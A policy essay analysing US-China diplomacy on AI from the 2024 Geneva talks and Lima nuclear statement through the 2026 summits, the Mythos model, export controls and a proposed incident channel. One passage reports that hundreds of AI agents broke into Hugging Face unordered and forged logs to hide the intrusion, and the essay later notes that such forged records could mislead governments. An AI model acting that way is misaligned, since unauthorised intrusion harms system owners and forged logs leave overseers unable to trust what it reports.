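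The commitment might also weaken if circumstances changed. Suppose, in the example above, that a rival's faster missiles raised the value of quick retaliation from 1 to 5. Handing the decision to AI would then make sense if it added less than five percentage points to the risk of accidental war. A government tempted to do so could automate in secret, as the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Other countries could cite the statement as a standard, but it would not help them detect the violation.

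### What changed between May and November

The same two presidents were in power for the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement, so a change of leader cannot explain the different results. There is little sign that either man changed his estimate of the danger in the six months between the two events, and the American export controls remained in place. The main difference was the subject. China became willing to endorse the nuclear principle in public, for reasons still unknown outside Beijing.

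Another American president would probably have accepted the nuclear statement, since it fitted existing policy and required no military concession. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, had lost the election to Donald Trump eleven days earlier, and either of them could have agreed to it. It is less certain that Trump would have spent a year negotiating it. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

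The refusal to trade chips may have depended more on the president. In 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, an AI chip less powerful than Nvidia's best, and Sullivan criticised the decision. It shows that another plausible president could weigh chip sales differently while facing the same rival. However, Trump did not ask for safety commitments in return, so the decision does not show that he would have traded chips for them in 2024. Xi had no obvious challenger by 2024, so it is hard to name the substitute leader that Jervis's test requires.

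The terms agreed in Lima fit the structural explanation. They covered a capability that neither side wanted, and they left out export controls and anything that would need inspectors. Fear of an accidental nuclear war still mattered, because without it the statement would have ruled out a useful capability. But many people besides Biden and Xi shared that fear, and Sullivan thought it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

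The two attempts suggest that weaker forms of agreement are not always easier to reach. Talks require less of governments than a shared statement, yet the Geneva talks broke down over their agenda while the nuclear statement succeeded. The statement did not restart the talks. Biden's officials held no second round before leaving office in January 2025, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two countries went more than two years after Geneva without another official dialogue on AI.

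## The United States and China in 2026: three summits on AI

The official dialogue that lapsed after Geneva resumed in 2026, and Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in six months. Xi was also in power in 2024, but the United States now had a different president and AI had become much more capable, so a comparison with 2024 can't show which of these changes mattered. A comparison with 2025 is more useful because Trump was already president. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that a second round of talks never reached the agenda after he took over, so something later changed his policy while he was in office.

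### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead it let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems. By July this programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the two governments.

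Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. He was already leading the trade negotiations with China, and the trade teams began to discuss AI before Trump flew to Beijing for a summit on 13–15 May. Bessent told CNBC there that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On the way home, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

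On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as an early sign that the American government was less ready for the talks than the Chinese government.

### Washington restricts American models

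On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. It encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it, so that security agencies can measure its hacking abilities against a secret benchmark.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the government used export control law to restrict foreign access to both models, fearing that foreign adversaries and criminals would bypass the safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted its controls on Fable, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

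The June restrictions kept an American product off the market for a time, which is the best evidence that the administration took the new danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that Trump feared the race itself, because the government said it was worried about who might get hold of the models. A president who cared only about staying ahead of China would also have wanted to keep them out of foreign hands.

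### Rogue agents and the Washington summit

In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide the break-in. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. Nobody had ordered the attack, so it was a different kind of danger from the one Bessent had described in May. If the agents had entered a Chinese power grid instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States was attacking it.

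The two sides prepared for talks that summer with overlapping but different concerns. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that the American side wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information. It also feared that China would soon have its own equivalent of Mythos and wanted to complain that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American models. The Chinese side doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough.

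Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. According to Mint, Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

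The summit produced a channel for AI incidents and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next session is due in November. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be putting on the brakes. He also opposed sharing technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

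### What the incident channel would have to carry

The White House did not define an "incident" or name the officials who would answer a call. People close to the Chinese negotiators attributed the missing details to a lack of time and said the two sides would take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published after the summit by 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster. The commentary called for the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, which events each must report and how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report.

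Deciding what to share is harder than it looks. Suppose that an AI agent running on American servers breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered the attack. Washington uses the channel to deny it. An innocent government would always deny it, but a guilty one would too, say nine times out of ten, so the denial lowers Beijing's estimate only to about 28%. If Washington also hands over technical records that an innocent government could produce 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake 20% of the time, Beijing's estimate falls to about 10%.

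Useful records would reveal something about how American companies run their most advanced models, so even a crisis channel involves a mild form of the transparency-security trade-off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also forged logs, so an honest government might pass on false records without knowing it. A channel that carried only assurances would be easy to set up but would help little in a crisis.

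### Chip rules and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now needed a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* also reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. He told reporters that day, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

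The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November went well despite the rule. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and Trump said there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Xi called for closer communication on AI to guard against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

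The next day, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing this agreement in three ways. He said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would require a human to approve each target a drone selects, while the last would allow a general to order an attack and let machines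 choose every target.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. But on the same day, the presidents and Vladimir Putin, who was also in Shenzhen, issued a written declaration that repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

A second session of the AI dialogue was due soon afterwards, on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The report says officials had already held several rounds of talks on the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the session went ahead, or what it produced if it did.

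### The American and Chinese accounts

The two governments described each summit differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal announcement. In interviews, Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors and Trump of possible guardrails. | The foreign ministry announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI. |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Both leaders would use the new term. | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". |
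| Shenzhen, November | No written account in the days after the meeting. Trump announced joint guardrails and Bessent an agreement on military decisions. | Closer communication on AI's safety risks, and AI always under human control. Nothing on military decisions. |

The two governments' September accounts match most closely, and their main difference is trivial. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the new name that the White House said both leaders had accepted. When the two governments negotiated a text, as they had in Lima in 2024, they could describe the same agreement.

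The November accounts differ more. The phrase about human control in the Chinese account is compatible with what Bessent described, but China has used it about AI of every kind, including chatbots and factory software. Perhaps the presidents discussed military decisions and Chinese officials left this out because nobody had settled the wording. Or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more definite than it was. The report of an agreement on military AI comes only from one American official's summary of a conversation, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

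### Have the leaders changed their minds?

Trump's expressed concern about AI rose and fell during 2026. He talked about guardrails in May but later dismissed the idea of brakes. In September he favoured leaving the technology where it was, and by November he worried that it might be "too super". In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

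He also had domestic reasons to sound more worried. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties opposed the unchecked building of data centres. A series of technical failures had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Jervis warned that the fear a leader expresses when announcing an agreement may be a rationalisation, and in this case it may also have been a response to voters.

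Bessent has been more consistent, though he now talks about more dangers. In May he wanted to keep models away from criminals and terrorists. By 10 November, after the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and in November he still called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

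Xi's public position hardly changed. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always be under human control, and he said much the same in Washington and Shenzhen. He may repeat this out of conviction or just as a formula. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports him adding that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which is also an argument against chip controls. At a G20 meeting in September, China also signed principles that discourage governments from making rules specifically for AI. Trump therefore had some basis for saying that Xi, too, wanted to leave the technology alone.

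A leader would show a change of mind more convincingly by giving up something he values to reduce AI risk, which neither Trump nor Xi has done. Trump could delay a model because it was dangerous even in American hands, or accept a smaller lead in return for Chinese restraint. Xi could restrict the release of China's most capable open models, which anyone can download and modify, even though they are central to China's plans for spreading its technology abroad.

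Even a sincere change of view might not affect policy. Trump may really have become more worried in November and still been far below the level of worry at which, in the race game, he would want limits.

### A shared threat or a change of mind?

Mythos clearly changed what American officials believed about AI's hacking abilities. Before the Beijing summit, Bessent called the previous month's progress "a step change in the power of one large language model". Policy then changed too, and within six weeks of Anthropic's announcement the administration had agreed to restart a dialogue it had ignored for more than a year.

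But these beliefs were mostly about misuse, while the danger estimate concerns a disaster caused by racing itself. Governments can make it harder for criminals to misuse AI by testing models, fixing software and warning each other, all without slowing AI development. Any leader might therefore accept fear of criminals as a reason to talk, even one who does not want to restrain the race.

A wide range of people drew this conclusion from Mythos, which supports the structural explanation. Bessent wanted talks, and so did Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tougher chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander proposed regular exchanges between technical experts. Each side would adopt whatever safety measures it thought wise without asking for anything in return, so neither government would have to trust the other to reciprocate.

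People drew very different conclusions from the same events about limits on AI. Kratsios rejected anything that resembled global governance. McGuire wanted an agreement that would constrain Chinese AI and, to a lesser extent, American AI. Jeremie Harris, a China hawk who came to support a treaty that summer, wanted to restrain China so that the United States would have room to be careful. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI called for "pacing the frontier", and one Democratic member of Congress demanded a pause in advanced AI development. A president who held any of these views except Kratsios's would have had different aims in Beijing. The shock of Mythos seems to have been enough to persuade almost anyone to negotiate, but what they would want from the negotiations still depended on their other beliefs.

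Mythos alone does not explain China's interest in talks, because some of that interest came earlier. AI Safety China reports that in January a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official talks, and that in February Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. A Chinese standards committee had published guidelines in September 2025 that covered loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Singer adds that the Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

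In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed such risks as academic. By 2026, even before Mythos, Chinese institutions had come to take them more seriously. Xi was in power throughout, so a change of leader can't explain this, but better models and several years of work by Chinese scientists might. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi led the change, followed it or merely allowed it.

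### Talking from a lead

Bessent argued that being ahead allowed the United States to negotiate without looking weak. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. The same confidence made Trump unwilling to share anything. In 1946, the American monopoly on atomic weapons also made it easy for Washington to propose an agreement but hard for it to take the first step in carrying one out.

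The American lead may be smaller than the year or more that Trump claims. In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Chinese models were a matter of months behind. In March the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in a popular ranking, according to Fudan University. The United States was much further ahead in private investment in AI, with about 23 times as much as China.

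Trump's beliefs about the size of the American lead therefore matter, whatever its real size. If he came to think that China had nearly caught up, he might be less opposed to opening up because there would be less to protect. But he might also lose the confidence that lets him talk. American officials' response to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, suggests the second reaction is more likely. They accused its maker of copying an American model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

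### Trade and Chinese motives

The AI talks began in the trade negotiations and remained part of them, so AI safety may have been just a convenient agenda item for two governments that wanted successful summits. Chinese officials told American officials that they considered the talks a major result of the September meeting. The White House announced the dialogue along with a Chinese promise to buy American coal.

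China had plenty to gain from good relations with Trump. The trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, and his officials were divided over chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Xi's warmth in Shenzhen was an attempt to stop a "spiral" of new controls. Xi could have agreed to a dialogue to protect these interests, even if he had no fear of AI.

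However, China does not seem to have agreed to the AI talks in exchange for chips. In May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. It asked for a share of the revenue and for the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering, but it did not ask for safety commitments. By November Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips. The rules of 16 November then made chips harder to get, but Xi still endorsed cooperation on AI safety three days later. The two governments kept chips and AI safety separate, at least for a week, whereas a dispute over chips had dominated their meeting in Geneva two years earlier.

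Chinese scholars disagree about the value of the talks. Xiao sees real convergence on safety but also growing mistrust, and criticizes Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda of its own by early September. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete, and warned against "excessive illusions". The Fudan analysts consider chips the easiest way to test whether both sides are sincere.

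These writers would struggle to say in public that Xi was uninterested in safety, so their silence means little. But their reading of American policy is close to what Trump and Bessent have said, so they do not seem to have misunderstood it.

### Who would carry out an agreement?

Even if both presidents wanted limits on AI, neither has an institution that could put them into effect. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where power lies mostly with people who can't test advanced models rather than with those who know how.

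In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models that the leading companies submit voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. The White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has much more influence but is an awkward partner for Chinese officials, since it spies on them. The Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little experience of AI.

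China spreads authority over AI among regulators, planning and industry ministries, the security services and the army. Its closest counterpart to CAISI is a network of universities and laboratories that does not itself test models, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side at Geneva but seems to have little part in the new dialogue. In October a reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman when the dialogue would meet, and she suggested asking the responsible department, according to a brief Beijing Daily report, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. He Lifeng, who now leads the Chinese side, has high rank and close ties to the planning ministry, but his main responsibilities are finance and trade.

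Asia Society concludes that a summit without such institutions produces "a channel rather than a process". Its main example is the Geneva talks, which did not survive the change of American president. The argument is persuasive for anything that requires inspectors or agreed tests. It explains less about why the two governments haven't agreed on limits in principle, because governments seldom build an agency to enforce a treaty they don't want. The institutions are also weak partly by choice. Trump's officials could have given CAISI more money and authority in 2026, and a president who feared AI more might have done so. The strength of these institutions therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, though even a determined president would need years to build them.

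### If someone else had been president

If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, she would very probably have agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. She was vice president when the Geneva talks began, and she might have held a second round before Mythos made it urgent. A more hawkish Republican would have seen the same danger from criminals. Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell China the best chips, but a hawk who agrees with him could still want a hotline. As in 2024, Xi has no obvious substitute, but the earlier calls by Chinese experts suggest that another Chinese leader would have had plenty of advice in favour of talks.

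Harris might have asked for more than Trump did. If she had taken the advice of people like McGuire, she could have proposed modest limits on both countries. She would still have needed to verify them, and she would have faced the same pressure to tighten chip controls, which analysts expect Democrats in the new Congress to push for in January. She would also have been less likely to announce an agreement that had not been written down. Trump's personal style probably made the results vaguer, but his friendliness with Xi may have helped keep the dispute over chips from disrupting the talks.

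The terms reflect what each government could agree to without giving anything up.

| Result | Grade of agreement | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, agreed in May | Talks | One session in September and a second planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel, agreed in September | Crisis channel | Agreed in both governments' written accounts, with no public definition of an incident |
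| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Less than a shared statement | Described by Bessent but absent from any written text |
| Joint guardrails, November | At most a promise of further talks | No content or timetable |
| Binding limits with monitoring | None | Neither government has proposed any |

The incident channel goes beyond anything Biden and Xi agreed on AI. The November understanding on military decisions is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is a weaker commitment, because it is still unwritten, while both governments published the Lima sentence in the same words. Trump and Xi could put the understanding in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they planned to meet again.
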